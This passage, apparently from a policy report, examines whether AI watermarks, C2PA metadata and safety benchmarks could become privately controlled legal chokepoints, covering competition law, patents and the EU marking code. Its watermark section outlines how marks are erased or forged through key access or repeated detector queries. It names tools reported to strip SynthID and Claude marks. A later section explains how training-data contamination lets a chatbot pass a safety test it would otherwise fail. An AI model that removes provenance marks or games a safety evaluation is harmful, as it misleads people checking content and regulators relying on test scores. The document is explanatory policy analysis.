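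The General Court relaxed it in *Microsoft* (2007). Microsoft had withheld technical information that competitors needed to make their server software work properly with Windows, and argued that the information was a valuable trade secret. The court upheld the Commission's €497m fine and its order to disclose the information. The court found it enough that the refusal held back technical development and threatened to eliminate effective competition. After the 2004 order, Microsoft had asked licensees for 2.98% of their revenue for the secret information alone. It cut the rate to 0.5% in May 2007 and moved to a flat fee of €10,000 that October, a month after the court's ruling. The EU courts also upheld most of an €899m penalty for the earlier prices.

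*Android Auto* (2025) went further. Google had refused to make an app for finding and booking car chargers work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The Court of Justice held that access did not have to be indispensable if a dominant company had built its platform for other companies to use as well. Google could refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or was technically impossible. Otherwise, it had to develop what was needed within a reasonable time, but could charge a fair fee.

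A watermark detector that outside developers can already connect to looks quite like such a platform, while a secret set of test questions that its owner uses only internally does not. The security defence could easily decide a case about either, since releasing the detector's key or the test questions can make them useless. But a company that runs a detector can often answer queries without revealing the key, so the defence seems stronger against a demand for the key than against a demand for access.

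German law also has a rule for patents on market standards. In the *Orange Book* case (2009), about recordable CDs, the Federal Court of Justice allowed a user to resist an injunction from a dominant owner that had made no FRAND promise. The user first had to make an unconditional offer that the owner could not lawfully refuse, and then pay or deposit royalties as if it had a licence.

US courts rarely order a company to share with competitors. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court limited the exception largely to cases where a monopolist ends a voluntary and apparently profitable arrangement to hurt a rival. A court can also order sharing as a remedy for another violation. The law firm Steptoe cites as an example the order that requires Google to license certain search data to competitors. Either rule is unlikely to force a company to share a detector it has always kept private.

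### Winning the mandate by lobbying

The owner of a safety technique might ask a legislature to require it. Under the *Noerr* doctrine, named after a 1961 Supreme Court case, antitrust law does not punish companies for genuinely petitioning the government, even if they want a law that will hurt their rivals.

Competition law can apply to lobbying within a private standards body. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. The proposal to allow it lost by four votes. Many state and local governments routinely turned the code into law, so the steel makers argued that competition law protected their campaign as it protects lobbying of government. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this argument because the association was a private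 body whose members had commercial interests in the outcome.

The ruling leaves a gap, though, because the plastic maker recovered damages only for sales it lost through the code's own influence on buyers. It did not seek damages for sales it lost because governments adopted the code, and most of the harm from a mandated AI technique would come from its adoption into law.

Lying to a regulator may also fall outside the protection. The FTC took that view when it revived the Unocal case. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *AstraZeneca* (2012) that a dominant company had abused its position by misleading patent offices. That ruling would be harder to apply to an owner that was not yet dominant when it misled a code's drafters and became dominant only after the code named its technique.

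### Do owners have too much protection or too little?

US agencies currently lean toward patent owners, but policy has changed with each administration, according to the patent-risk firm RPX. A 2013 policy statement emphasised holdup, and a 2019 replacement supported injunctions in FRAND disputes. The Biden administration withdrew the 2019 statement without replacing it.

The US Justice Department set out its current position in Disney's antitrust suit against InterDigital, which owns video-compression patents. It told the court in October 2025 that "charging high prices does not by itself constitute exclusionary conduct", according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Statement in Disney’s Case Against InterDigital Urges Caution* (2025). It also said that owning an SEP does not prove market power. The department repeated this in April 2026 in a dispute between Samsung and Netlist. Samsung alleges a false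 licensing promise much like the one in *Broadcom*, but the department took no position on whether those allegations were sufficient. The US patent office (USPTO) has set up a working group on SEPs and filed court papers supporting stronger patent remedies.

The department is right that some standards fail and others face competition. Its argument is much weaker for a technique the law requires, because customers cannot choose a rival standard.

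Those who think patent owners are under-protected point to inventors like Robert Kearns, who spent decades in court after carmakers used his intermittent windscreen wiper without a licence. Dina Kallay, a senior Justice Department antitrust official, uses the story to show that a patent does not guarantee market power. *The Politicization of IP Protection*, a paper from the US research centre ICLE, sets out the view that holdup is a problem of incomplete contracts that contract law should deal with. Like Sidak, it argues that weak enforcement reduces the incentive to innovate.

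On the other side, ACT's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Brief* (2025) argues that patent owners evade FRAND promises by coercing users and exploiting their greater knowledge in negotiations. ACT represents small app developers but also receives funding from Apple, a frequent defendant in patent cases. Disney accuses InterDigital of a "hold-up" of streaming companies around the world, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney Warns of InterDigital’s Global Streaming Patent ‘Hold-Up’* (2025).

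The contract-law view is persuasive when there is a contract, as in *Microsoft v. Motorola*, where the court dealt with an inflated demand without ruling on monopoly. But developers have no contract to enforce if the owner has promised nothing.

### KeeeX and the C2PA standard

At least one dispute over an AI safety technique has reached court. KeeeX, a small French company, owns a European patent on a way of verifying that digital data are authentic and unaltered. In June 2025 it filed an infringement suit against Adobe, OpenAI, the camera-software firm Truepic, the C2PA coalition and a related foundation. KeeeX (2025) objects in particular to the defendants "making the protected process open source worldwide". Steptoe notes that the patent is allegedly essential to C2PA's standard for signed metadata, which many companies use to comply with laws such as California's AI Transparency Act.

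KeeeX sued in the Unified Patent Court, which serves 18 EU countries. In March 2026 the appeal judges limited the case to harm in those countries, excluding claims about the UK, Ireland, Spain and three other countries, according to Wolters Kluwer's *KeeeXed Out*. The defendants have asked the court to revoke the patent. GreyB's *Keeex vs. Adobe* listed the case as still in its written phase in July 2026, and the court has not decided whether the patent is valid or infringed.

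C2PA's royalty-free terms bind only its participants, so an outsider can still sue. Wolters Kluwer therefore does not regard the case as a FRAND dispute. If KeeeX has made no promise, the *Huawei* steps don't protect the defendants, who would have to rely on the narrower exceptions for refusals to license. Most of the defendants are much larger than KeeeX, so the case hardly fits the pattern of a dominant developer shutting out small rivals. KeeeX may simply be an inventor that wants payment for a method others are giving away. But if it won an injunction that covered the specification, developers of every size could lose a free way to comply.

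### An invented owner of a required watermark

Suppose a company owns the patent on the only watermark that regulators accept and runs the only detector for it. The company asks a small developer for $5m a year, although before the mandate the watermark was worth $0.2m a year more than the best alternative.

If the owner has made a FRAND promise, the developer can say it will take a licence and offer about $0.1m, half of that advantage. In Germany, it may then have to provide security based on the $5m demand or risk an injunction. In England, it can ask a court to set the rate, but must accept the result. In the United States, it can sue for breach of contract, and a judge who followed *Microsoft v. Motorola* would probably set a royalty far below $5m. The legal fees could exceed a year's royalty at that lower rate, so the promise helps most if several developers share them or a larger one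 sues first.

The owner's promise would not help the developer get access to the detector, but a law that requires free access, such as California's, would.

| What the owner does | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Demands $5m despite a FRAND promise | Limits on injunctions; a court may set the rate | Contract claim; antitrust claim if the promise was false from the start |
| Hid its patent and made no promise | Possible case for unfair prices | Antitrust case only if drafters would have chosen another technique |
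| Disclosed its patent, made no promise, and refuses a licence | Unlawful only in exceptional circumstances | Almost always lawful |
| Refuses access to the detector | Possible abuse, unless security justifies it | Almost always lawful |
| Disclosed its patent, made no promise, and charges $5m | Possible abuse, but hard to prove | Lawful |

If the owner has made no promise, the developer's best chance is in the EU. The developer would first have to show that the owner is dominant, which should be fairly easy if regulators accept no other watermark. If the owner refused to license the patent, the next question would be whether another image generator counts as a new product under *IMS Health*, or whether the looser test in *Microsoft* is enough. The claim over the detector is stronger if the owner already lets other companies connect to it.

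Timing may matter more than any of these tests. The charging-app company asked Google for access in 2018, Italy's competition authority ruled in its favour in 2021, and the Court of Justice issued its judgment in 2025. A competition authority can order temporary access in urgent cases but seldom does. A small developer that cannot legally sell its product is unlikely to survive a seven-year wait.

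## Is AI watermarking becoming a chokepoint?

No company yet owns a watermark that every AI developer has to use. Google comes closest with SynthID, which now marks images from OpenAI and Nvidia as well as its own. Google also runs a detector that reads all of those marks. How much power this gives Google depends on how watermarks work and what the EU's marking code requires, and it differs for images, text and signed metadata.

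### How a watermark and its detector work

A watermark is useless without a detector built to read it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder network that adds a faint pattern to a finished image and a matching decoder network that looks for it. Because the encoder works on finished images, it can mark the output of any image generator, including a competitor's. The decoder also reads a hidden message. In the version Google offers to partners, this message is 136 bits long in a 512 by 512 pixel image, according to the trade site PPC Land, which is more than enough to record which company's system made the image.

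Text watermarks work through word choice. A language model often has several next words that would do equally well, and it normally picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermarking model replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the few words that came before. The text reads normally, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match the key.

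A simplified version shows how the check works. Suppose the model draws two different candidate words each time, the key gives each a score of 0 or 1 that looks random, and the model writes the word with the higher score. The chosen word scores 0 only if both candidates do, which happens a quarter of the time. So three-quarters of the words in marked text score 1, compared with about half in ordinary text. Over n choices, marked text has on average n/4 more high-scoring words than ordinary text. The count in ordinary text has a standard deviation of √n/2, so the gap is

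(n/4) ÷ (√n/2) = √n/2 standard deviations.

With 16 choices, the gap is 2 standard deviations, and ordinary text would reach the marked average by luck about one time in 26. With 100 choices, the gap is 5 standard deviations, and this would happen less than once in a million times. The text version of SynthID runs several rounds like this for each word. Long passages are therefore easier to detect than short ones, and computer code is harder to detect than prose because the model has fewer free choices.

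### Why owners restrict detectors and keys

Someone who obtained the key could pick low-scoring words to erase the mark, or high-scoring words to forge it. Even if the key stays secret, an attacker with access to an open detector can alter an image slightly, run the detector, and repeat until it no longer finds the mark. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting how often people can query the detector, or giving trusted customers only the encoder, as defences. A company with only the encoder could mark its own images but would depend on Google to read the marks.

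The security argument is sound, but secrecy has not fully protected SynthID. In March 2026 Alosh Denny, working independently, analysed about 123,000 images from Google's Gemini and found that the watermark used fixed frequencies. Denny built a tool that disrupted most of that pattern without visibly harming the image, and the same knowledge could help someone forge the mark, PPC Land reports. Denny measured damage to the pattern, which doesn't quite show that Google's detector would miss the image. Text watermarks face similar attacks. The developer Guillaume Meyer has released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre. If attackers can get this far without the detector, keeping it closed makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them.

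Signed metadata doesn't need a secret detector. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with a matching public key, which doesn't help anyone forge one. Any software that follows the C2PA standard can read the metadata on a file made by Claude, but a screenshot removes that metadata.

### What the EU code requires

The Commission published the EU's marking code on 10 June 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) applies two layers of marking, signed metadata and a watermark, to images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. Plain text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. Text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no watermark.

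A provider may buy its watermark from another company or rely on one that a model's developer built in, but it remains legally responsible if the mark fails. Vendors of marking tools can sign the code too. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the providers' section, according to the European Commission. They include KeeeX, the French company suing over C2PA's standard.

The code will also let a provider use a different technique, or just one, if it can prove to the authorities that the technique meets the Act's requirements at least as well. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the provider can use its own documented tests as proof, subject to the authorities' review. This option is the code's best protection against a chokepoint, because a regulator cannot reject a watermark merely for being unfamiliar.

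The weakness is that the code sets no threshold for how robust a mark must be. Marks must survive compression, cropping, screenshots and deliberate attacks as far as is technically feasible and "in alignment with the state of the art". If one company's watermark becomes the state of the art, regulators could expect everyone else to match it. The Commission's AI Office may later endorse benchmarks after consulting a task force of signatories. As a signatory, Google could help shape the benchmarks that competing watermarks would have to meet.

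#### Detection

The code limits what a provider can charge for detection. Each provider must offer a free detector for its own content, as a public specification, software or an online service. A provider with fewer than 1,000,000 monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but only if the detector is costly to run and the fee is proportionate to those costs. Regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must always have free access with no limit on volume. A provider may restrict its detector for plain text to verified experts, because text detection is less reliable.

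A provider that retires a detector must replace it with one that reads the old marks at least as well. If the provider closes down without a replacement, it must hand its own detector to the authorities. These rules keep old content checkable, but they don't give a developer that licensed the watermark any right to keep using it.

These rules generally protect people who check content better than developers who need a watermark. A small developer that licenses a watermark from a vendor must offer the public a free detector, and nothing in the code clearly stops the vendor from charging the developer to run that detector. Vendors that sign the code accept its commitments for their own tools "as appropriate", which might include free detection, but they don't have to sign.

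#### Interoperability

Someone checking an image usually doesn't know which company's generator made it, and may have to try one detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one of four solutions:

1. A standard, public way for software to send a file to the relevant detectors and interpret their answers.
2. A publicly readable signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use.
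3. A shared detector run by a group of signatories, which any other signatory can join.
4. Another solution that works comparably well.

None of the four requires an owner to reveal its key. Under the first two, each owner still runs its own detector. The third comes closest to shared control and explicitly includes small firms, but the code doesn't specify whether members can charge newcomers to join.

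Google will probably choose some form of shared detection. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, wrote that Google was working with other AI companies on "interoperable watermarking tools using SynthID". If companies must adopt SynthID to take part, the tools would be interoperable only in a limited sense. The code seems to rule out such a requirement, since a shared detector must be open to other signatories and work with other detectors.

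#### Patents

The code sets no licensing terms for watermark patents, such as a royalty cap, and doesn't ask owners for a FRAND promise or require anyone to disclose a patent. Yet developers of marking and detection techniques took part in drafting it, according to the European Commission. California's petrol regulator left a similar gap when it relied on Unocal's research.

The code does encourage signatories to use open standards and help write new ones. It acknowledges that watermarks still lack standards for both the technique and how detectors connect. If ETSI or CEN-CENELEC later writes such a standard, that body's patent policy will apply, but by then developers may have spent years building around a watermark whose owner made no licensing commitment.

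### How far SynthID has spread

Google began testing its SynthID watermark with a few cloud customers in August 2023. Nvidia became SynthID's first industry partner in early 2025, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. By May 2026, OpenAI, the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs had also adopted it. In June, Apple (2026) announced that photos edited with its AI tools would carry a hidden SynthID watermark. Google counted more than 10 billion watermarked items in May 2025 and more than 100 billion watermarked images and videos a year later.

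In October 2026 Google opened its detector website to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the site reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, adds that Apple will follow. OpenAI's own checker confirms only images from OpenAI's tools. So of these companies, only Google offers the public a single place to check several companies' marks.

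The website has daily limits, and its terms ban bulk checking by software, so a social network couldn't use it to scan every upload. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) describes a detection service that Google was testing on its cloud platform with Snap, Canva, Shutterstock and others. Google is too large for the code's fee exception, so charging for this service in the EU would be hard to reconcile with the duty to provide free detection. Google might argue that the free website already fulfils that duty.

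### Is there a workable substitute for images?

The best evidence that SynthID is hard to replace comes from Google's own test. In their 2025 paper, Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O, the version for partners, with watermarks from the research literature. They altered marked images in 30 ways, such as compressing, cropping, rotating or adding noise, and set each detector to flag only 0.1% of unmarked images. SynthID-O detected 99.72% of the marks and the next best method detected 83.37%, according to PPC Land. When the researchers combined several alterations at full strength, the figures were 98.06% and 55.96%.

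On the overall figures, SynthID-O would miss 2,800 of a million altered images, and its nearest rival would miss 166,300, about 59 times as many. But Google chose the alterations and the competitors, and it had spent years adapting SynthID to the kinds of damage it expected. The comparison also predates the code by eight months, and a competitor could have improved in that time.

Even at face value, the gap doesn't settle whether the weaker watermark is a legal substitute, because the layers are judged together under the code and metadata can make up for some missed watermarks. Suppose metadata survives on half of the images in circulation. A provider using the weaker watermark would identify 50% + (50% × 83.37%), or about 92% of its images, compared with just under 100% with SynthID-O. But metadata never survives a screenshot, so a regulator that tested only screenshots would still see the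 full difference. The Act also takes the cost of implementation into account, which helps a small developer if the better watermark is expensive.

Free alternatives include Meta's watermarks for images, audio and video, such as AudioSeal and Video Seal. Meta released them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the code commercially but contains no express promise about patents, so it may not protect users from patent claims. Older watermarking methods, which used mathematical transforms instead of neural networks, carry less patent risk because any patents filed on them in the 1990s have expired, but their watermarks are easier to damage.

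Google licenses its image watermark on largely private terms. Neither Massin's announcement nor OpenAI's help page on SynthID mentions a price, a contract length or what happens if a partnership ends. Google has released no encoder or decoder for images, so it can withhold SynthID without relying on a patent. A competitor with enough skill and computing power could read the paper and train its own encoder and decoder, but a patent on the design could still stop it.

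So far Google has shared SynthID with OpenAI and Apple, both direct competitors, which suggests it cares more about spreading the watermark than about denying it to rivals. But all five named partners are large or well-funded companies. Google gains more from adding Apple's photos to its system than from adding a small developer's, so it might offer the two very different terms.

### Text: an open method with private keys

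Google, by contrast, released the code for its text watermark under the Apache 2.0 licence in October 2024. The licence gives users a royalty-free right to use any patents the contributor holds that the released code necessarily infringes. This right is irrevocable unless the user sues someone for patent infringement over the same code. A developer that wrote its own version from Google's published paper, without using the code, might not get this protection.

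Anthropic describes Claude's text watermark as a version of Google's SynthID, but uses its own key, so the two companies cannot read each other's text watermarks. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a reliable way to limit it to the EU.

OpenAI watermarks text with a system called textGrain. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the system covers eligible EU users of ChatGPT and Codex, while customers who build on OpenAI's models can opt in anywhere. It detects about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false alarm rate of 1%, but only 17% after a quarter of the words are changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Since a leading developer's watermark performs this modestly, a small developer could plausibly argue that its own text watermark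 is good enough.

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access to text detection. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says access will start with researchers. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* limits it to bodies such as regulators, the media and researchers, plus "select enterprises" that must check Claude's marks for their own compliance. False alarms are a good reason for caution. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a teacher who checked 1,000 honest essays would wrongly suspect about ten students.

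#### Developers who build on someone else's model

Private keys do little harm to a rival that trains its own model, because the rival can use the open method with its own key. They matter more to a developer whose product runs on another company's model. That developer may have to mark its output and give users a detector, but the model's owner controls both the mark and the detector. The code encourages model owners to provide both but doesn't require them to. A developer building on Claude can apply for access to the text detector, and Anthropic decides whether to grant it.

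The developer of a small EU-based game described an example of this problem on Google's developer forum, in a question titled *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking*. The developer uses Gemini to write the game's scenes and has to mark the text unless Google already does. Google's documents mentioned text watermarks in the Gemini app, but the developer could find no clear statement about text from the paid Gemini API.

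Google's open-source code doesn't help the developer here, because the watermark is added as the model picks each word, and for Gemini that step runs on Google's computers. The developer could switch to an openly available model and watermark the text itself, or to a model whose owner confirms that it adds watermarks. Switching may be fairly easy for a game that only needs scenes written, but it would be much harder for a product that needs one particular model's abilities. In that case the model's owner can also prevent the developer from complying, even if it owns no watermark patent.

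### Signed metadata and the C2PA trust list

The code doesn't name C2PA, but it requires "relevant established standards" for metadata, and C2PA is the obvious one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all use it. AgentWiki's *C2PA* says the specifications are royalty-free, so the main patent risk comes from companies outside the C2PA coalition, such as KeeeX. The coalition is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, and its charter lets new members join if the steering committee approves.

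Control over certificates is a separate matter. Anyone can download the specification and sign a file, but a developer has to take three steps to get a certificate that traces back to C2PA's trust list:

1. It submits its product to C2PA's conformance programme, which evaluates the product's technical and security features.
2. It completes the programme's legal paperwork, and C2PA adds the product to a public list.
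3. It obtains a signing certificate from one of the certificate authorities on the trust list.

DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates, compares this to product certification rather than open-source participation. According to C2PA, some products may also have to prove that they are running on secure hardware each time they request a certificate.

Several features limit the coalition's power. Any certificate authority that meets the published policy can join the list (C2PA, 2025), so no single seller sets the price. One such authority, SSL.com, has offered a free one-year certificate with 2,500 trusted timestamps since June 2026 (SSL.com's *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*). A service that made 1,000 images a day and timestamped each one would keep the certificate but use up the free timestamps in less than three days.

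The coalition can still change the rules. On 1 January 2026 it froze an older, informal trust list that early adopters had used. Their certificates remain valid until they expire, according to C2PA, but SSL.com notes that checking software no longer has to recognise them. A developer that had signed files for years now had to pass the conformance programme to stay trusted. The change had good security reasons, since a list that admits anyone offers little assurance. But the coalition's steering committee has included Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so large AI developers have a say over the organisation that decides whether their small competitors' signatures are trusted.

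The EU code requires providers to sign their metadata, but it doesn't say that the certificate must be on a particular list. A developer that failed C2PA's evaluation, or could not afford it, could sign with an unlisted certificate and publish the means to verify it. It is unclear whether a national authority would accept a signature that most software marks as untrusted.

### How California and China differ

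California's AI Transparency Act puts less weight on watermarks than the EU code does. It doesn't cover text. The hidden disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible, and the provider's free detector must be able to read it. The law doesn't require a second layer. The firms above its million-user threshold are also the best able to develop their own watermark or negotiate for someone else's.

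One clause gives those large firms some power over smaller ones. If a covered provider licenses its AI system to another company, the contract must require that company to preserve the system's ability to add the disclosure. If the provider learns that the licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This is a sensible way to stop evasion, but a licensee replacing its supplier's watermark with another would have to ensure that the system could still add the required disclosure.

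California's rule for large platforms relies on a specification from a standards body. This favours C2PA over SynthID because watermarks do not have such a specification yet.

China relies mainly on metadata. Its labelling measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The hidden label records the content's AI origin, the service provider and a reference number. The measures encourage digital watermarks but don't require them. Platforms check the metadata and warn users when they find a label or other signs of AI generation.

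| | EU code | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Signatories of any size, though the Act's marking duty applies to all providers | Providers with over a million monthly users | Providers of AI services to the public |
| Is a watermark required? | Yes, in most cases | A hidden disclosure that is hard to remove; method open | No, only encouraged |
| Must plain text carry a hidden mark? | Yes, from 200 tokens | No | No, the duty covers file metadata |
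| Must providers offer a free detector? | Yes, with a narrow fee exception | Yes | No |
| Terms for patents | None | None | General rules for mandatory standards |

China's approach creates the least risk of a private chokepoint, because a developer can write a metadata field without anyone's permission or secret key. It also gives the weakest protection against someone who wants to hide where an image came from, because a screenshot removes the metadata. The EU's demand for a mark that survives editing makes owners of watermarking technology, such as Google, important. Regulators can't easily require robust marks without some dependence on these owners, at least until a free watermark performs as well as Google's SynthID.

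### Which layers are chokepoints?

The table applies the four conditions to each layer as it stood in early December 2026, mainly from the viewpoint of a developer selling in the EU.

| Layer | Must developers use it? | No workable substitute? | Can one owner withhold it? | No binding limit on terms? | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA specification | In practice, yes | Few established alternatives | Not the coalition; KeeeX might, if it wins | Members license free; KeeeX has no known promise | Only if KeeeX wins |
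| C2PA trust list | Probably, to be trusted | Unlisted certificates, if regulators accept them | Yes, the coalition | Published policy, which the coalition can change | Not now, but a possible one |
| SynthID for images | No, but some watermark is required | Others exist; SynthID did better in Google's test | Yes, Google | No public limit | Not yet |
| SynthID image detector | Only to read SynthID marks | None for those marks | Yes, Google | Google's commitments under the code | No, while Google honours the code |
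| SynthID method for text | No | Several others exist | No, the code is open | Apache 2.0 licence | No |
| Marking and detection inside a closed model | Yes, for products built on that model | Another model, if it is good enough | Yes, the model's owner | The code only encourages help | Sometimes |

SynthID for images does not meet the first two conditions, but it could come to meet both without a new law. The most important decision might be which benchmark the AI Office endorses. If the benchmark required a watermark to survive 95% of a set of alterations like Google's, SynthID-O would pass and the next best method in the 2025 test would not. A developer could then either partner with Google, without any promise about its terms to rely on, or pay to train something comparable. A pass mark of 80% would leave both methods available.

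Google's detector could also become more important than its watermark. If browsers, search engines and social networks check for SynthID first, a developer with a different watermark may comply with the law even though nobody reads its marks. Google already builds SynthID checks into Chrome and the Gemini app. The February 2027 deadline should help, provided signatories choose solutions that include small developers' detectors in the same checks. If most large companies share only Google's detector, a small developer would have a strong commercial reason to ask Google for a licence, even if no regulator required one.

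## Can a required safety evaluation be privately owned?

A law could require developers to pass a safety test before selling a model, just as the EU's code requires a watermark. If the test were privately owned, developers would need the owner's verdict as well as its technology. EU and US law don't stop a government from requiring such a test. Governments already rely on private building standards, medical billing codes and securities numbers, and courts have mostly let the owners keep their rights while limiting how they use those rights.

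### The parts of an evaluation suite

An evaluation suite includes test items (such as harmful requests to a chatbot), scoring rules and software. Its owner may also hold the scores of earlier models and issue a certificate to models that pass. Different laws protect these parts, and some are much easier to replace than others.

| Part | Main protection | Could a rival replace it? |
|---|---|---|
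| Test items | Copyright and secrecy | Yes, but the scores would not be comparable |
| Scoring rules | Copyright in the text, secrecy for a scoring model, occasionally a patent | Easily if the rules are public, with difficulty if a secret model does the scoring |
| Software | Copyright, occasionally a patent | Easily, because good free tools exist |
| Reference results | Secrecy, with little protection after publication | Only by testing the same earlier models again |
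| Right to certify | Trademark and any official recognition | Yes, but regulators and buyers may ignore the new certificate |

Copyright and secrecy can work together. The US Copyright Office lets owners register "secure tests" without leaving a complete copy on public file. The EU has a separate database right, which protects investment in collecting data but not in creating it, so it offers little to an owner that wrote its own questions. Patents matter least. Nobody can patent a test question. A new technical method of testing might qualify, but US and European law restrict patents on abstract ideas and mathematical methods.

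Reference results can determine which models pass a safety evaluation. AILuminate, a family of chatbot tests from the non-profit industry consortium MLCommons, grades each model against a reference system. A model is rated "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as the reference system, "Fair" if it gives more than 1.5 times as many, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. Suppose the reference system gives unsafe answers 2% of the time and a developer's model does so 2.5% of the time. The model is rated "Good". If the test's owner switches to a reference system with a 1% rate, the same model drops to "Fair" even though the questions haven't changed, and at 0.8% it drops to "Poor".

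US law limits the right to certify through its rules on certification marks, which are trademarks showing that a product meets a standard. A mark's owner can lose the registration by discriminating against products that meet the standard or by selling such products itself. The second rule would make it hard for an AI developer to run a certification mark for models like its own. But a testing company can instead sell its services under an ordinary trademark, which carries neither restriction.

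### Why good tests stay secret

A test score means little if the model has already learned the answers. Developers train models on enormous collections of text, which often include published test items. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen by accident. Even developers with policies against training on test data have trouble keeping it out, according to MLCommons (2026).

Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 10% of harmful requests it has never seen. Suppose also that half of a test's requests leaked into its training data, and it learned to refuse those specific requests. It would answer 5% of the test's requests unsafely, so a regulator with a 6% limit would pass it.

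Contamination can also hurt the developer. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a model that has memorised the answers looks more capable than it is, and its developer may have to add safeguards the model doesn't need.

MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a framework that rates tests against 57 ways they can fail. The median longevity score among 26 AI tests was 5 out of 100, while AILuminate scored 75. MLCommons has an obvious interest in that comparison, but the low median is easy to believe because any developer can spoil a test whose items are public, even unintentionally.

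A safety test is harder to keep secret than an exam. To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the secret prompts there, and the developer could record them. The evaluator can still keep the solutions to a maths test secret, but with a safety test the developer may need only the prompts to train the model to refuse. MLCommons therefore keeps reserve prompts and plans to replace existing ones when they no longer distinguish between models, which makes a good test suite expensive to maintain as well as to build.

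The evaluator also needs the developer's cooperation. Thousands of harmful requests would normally trigger a model provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons tests through direct agreements with providers. A large developer that disliked a test could refuse unless the law required it to take part.

Keeping test questions secret also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in them. FrontierMath, a mostly private maths test from the research group Epoch AI, had been in use for about a year and a half when a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 removals. A similar error rate in a required safety test could keep acceptable models off the market or let dangerous ones through, and a developer whose model failed would struggle to prove that the test was wrong.

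### Access, price and timing

A developer cannot run a secret test itself, so the test's owner decides who may take it, when, and at what price. The developer in the earlier worked example earned $10m a year from a regulated market. If it needed a passing score before it could start selling there, a three-month wait for the test would cost it $2.5m, however low the testing fee. It might pay a large part of that to move up the queue. If the law required a new test for every major update, the developer would face the same wait several times a year.

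An owner that also develops models could do more damage. It could test its own models first, learn about a competitor's model before release, or practise on questions the competitor never sees. As with a closed watermark detector, the competitor could not go ahead without the owner's permission.

### AILuminate's public practice and secret exam

AILuminate has about 24,000 prompts in each language, half for practice and half reserved for the official test. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four versions with different terms:

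| Version | Prompts | Scoring | May the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, under an open Creative Commons licence | Open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, under MLCommons' own licence | Open-source model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000, under MLCommons' own licence | MLCommons' private model | No |
| Official | 12,000, secret | MLCommons' private model | Yes |

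The software is free under the Apache 2.0 licence, so small developers can find and fix many problems before the official test. MLCommons says the online practice test gives "a very close approximation" to the official result, but only MLCommons can produce the official grade.

MLCommons also controls what people may say about the results. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* describe publishing unofficial results, including those from the free demo, as "strictly prohibited". This prevents developers from advertising practice scores as official, but a researcher who used the practice prompts to show that an official grade was too generous would also break the guidelines by publishing the finding. Trademark law alone probably couldn't stop a truthful report, so MLCommons may be able to enforce the ban only against researchers who agreed to its terms.

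Another rule forbids comparing AILuminate results with results from other tests. This is sensible for advertising, because scores from different tests rarely measure the same thing. But if AILuminate became a legal requirement, the rule would be a problem, because a developer would need that comparison to persuade a regulator to accept a substitute.

AILuminate is already moving closer to official standards. According to MLCommons, two ISO standards on AI testing cite its tests as examples, though examples aren't binding. The consortium argues that open tests let start-ups use the same methods as large companies "without licensing fees or proprietary dependencies". That is true of AILuminate's software and demo prompts, but not of its official test. MLCommons sees its role as turning the broad objectives in ISO standards into precise metrics. That step could also turn a general duty to test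 into a duty to use one organisation's test.

In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a programme to offer official testing as a service and issue a risk label for buyers. Its backers include the accounting firm KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The announcement did not include prices or a commitment to limit them.

### FrontierMath, a test owned by a developer

FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than safety, but its terms show what can happen when a developer pays for a test. OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems and owns them. Under the agreement described in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch can test any company's model and publish the score, but it needs OpenAI's written consent to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

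Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. It asked before launching the test in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% on the test, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch apologised.

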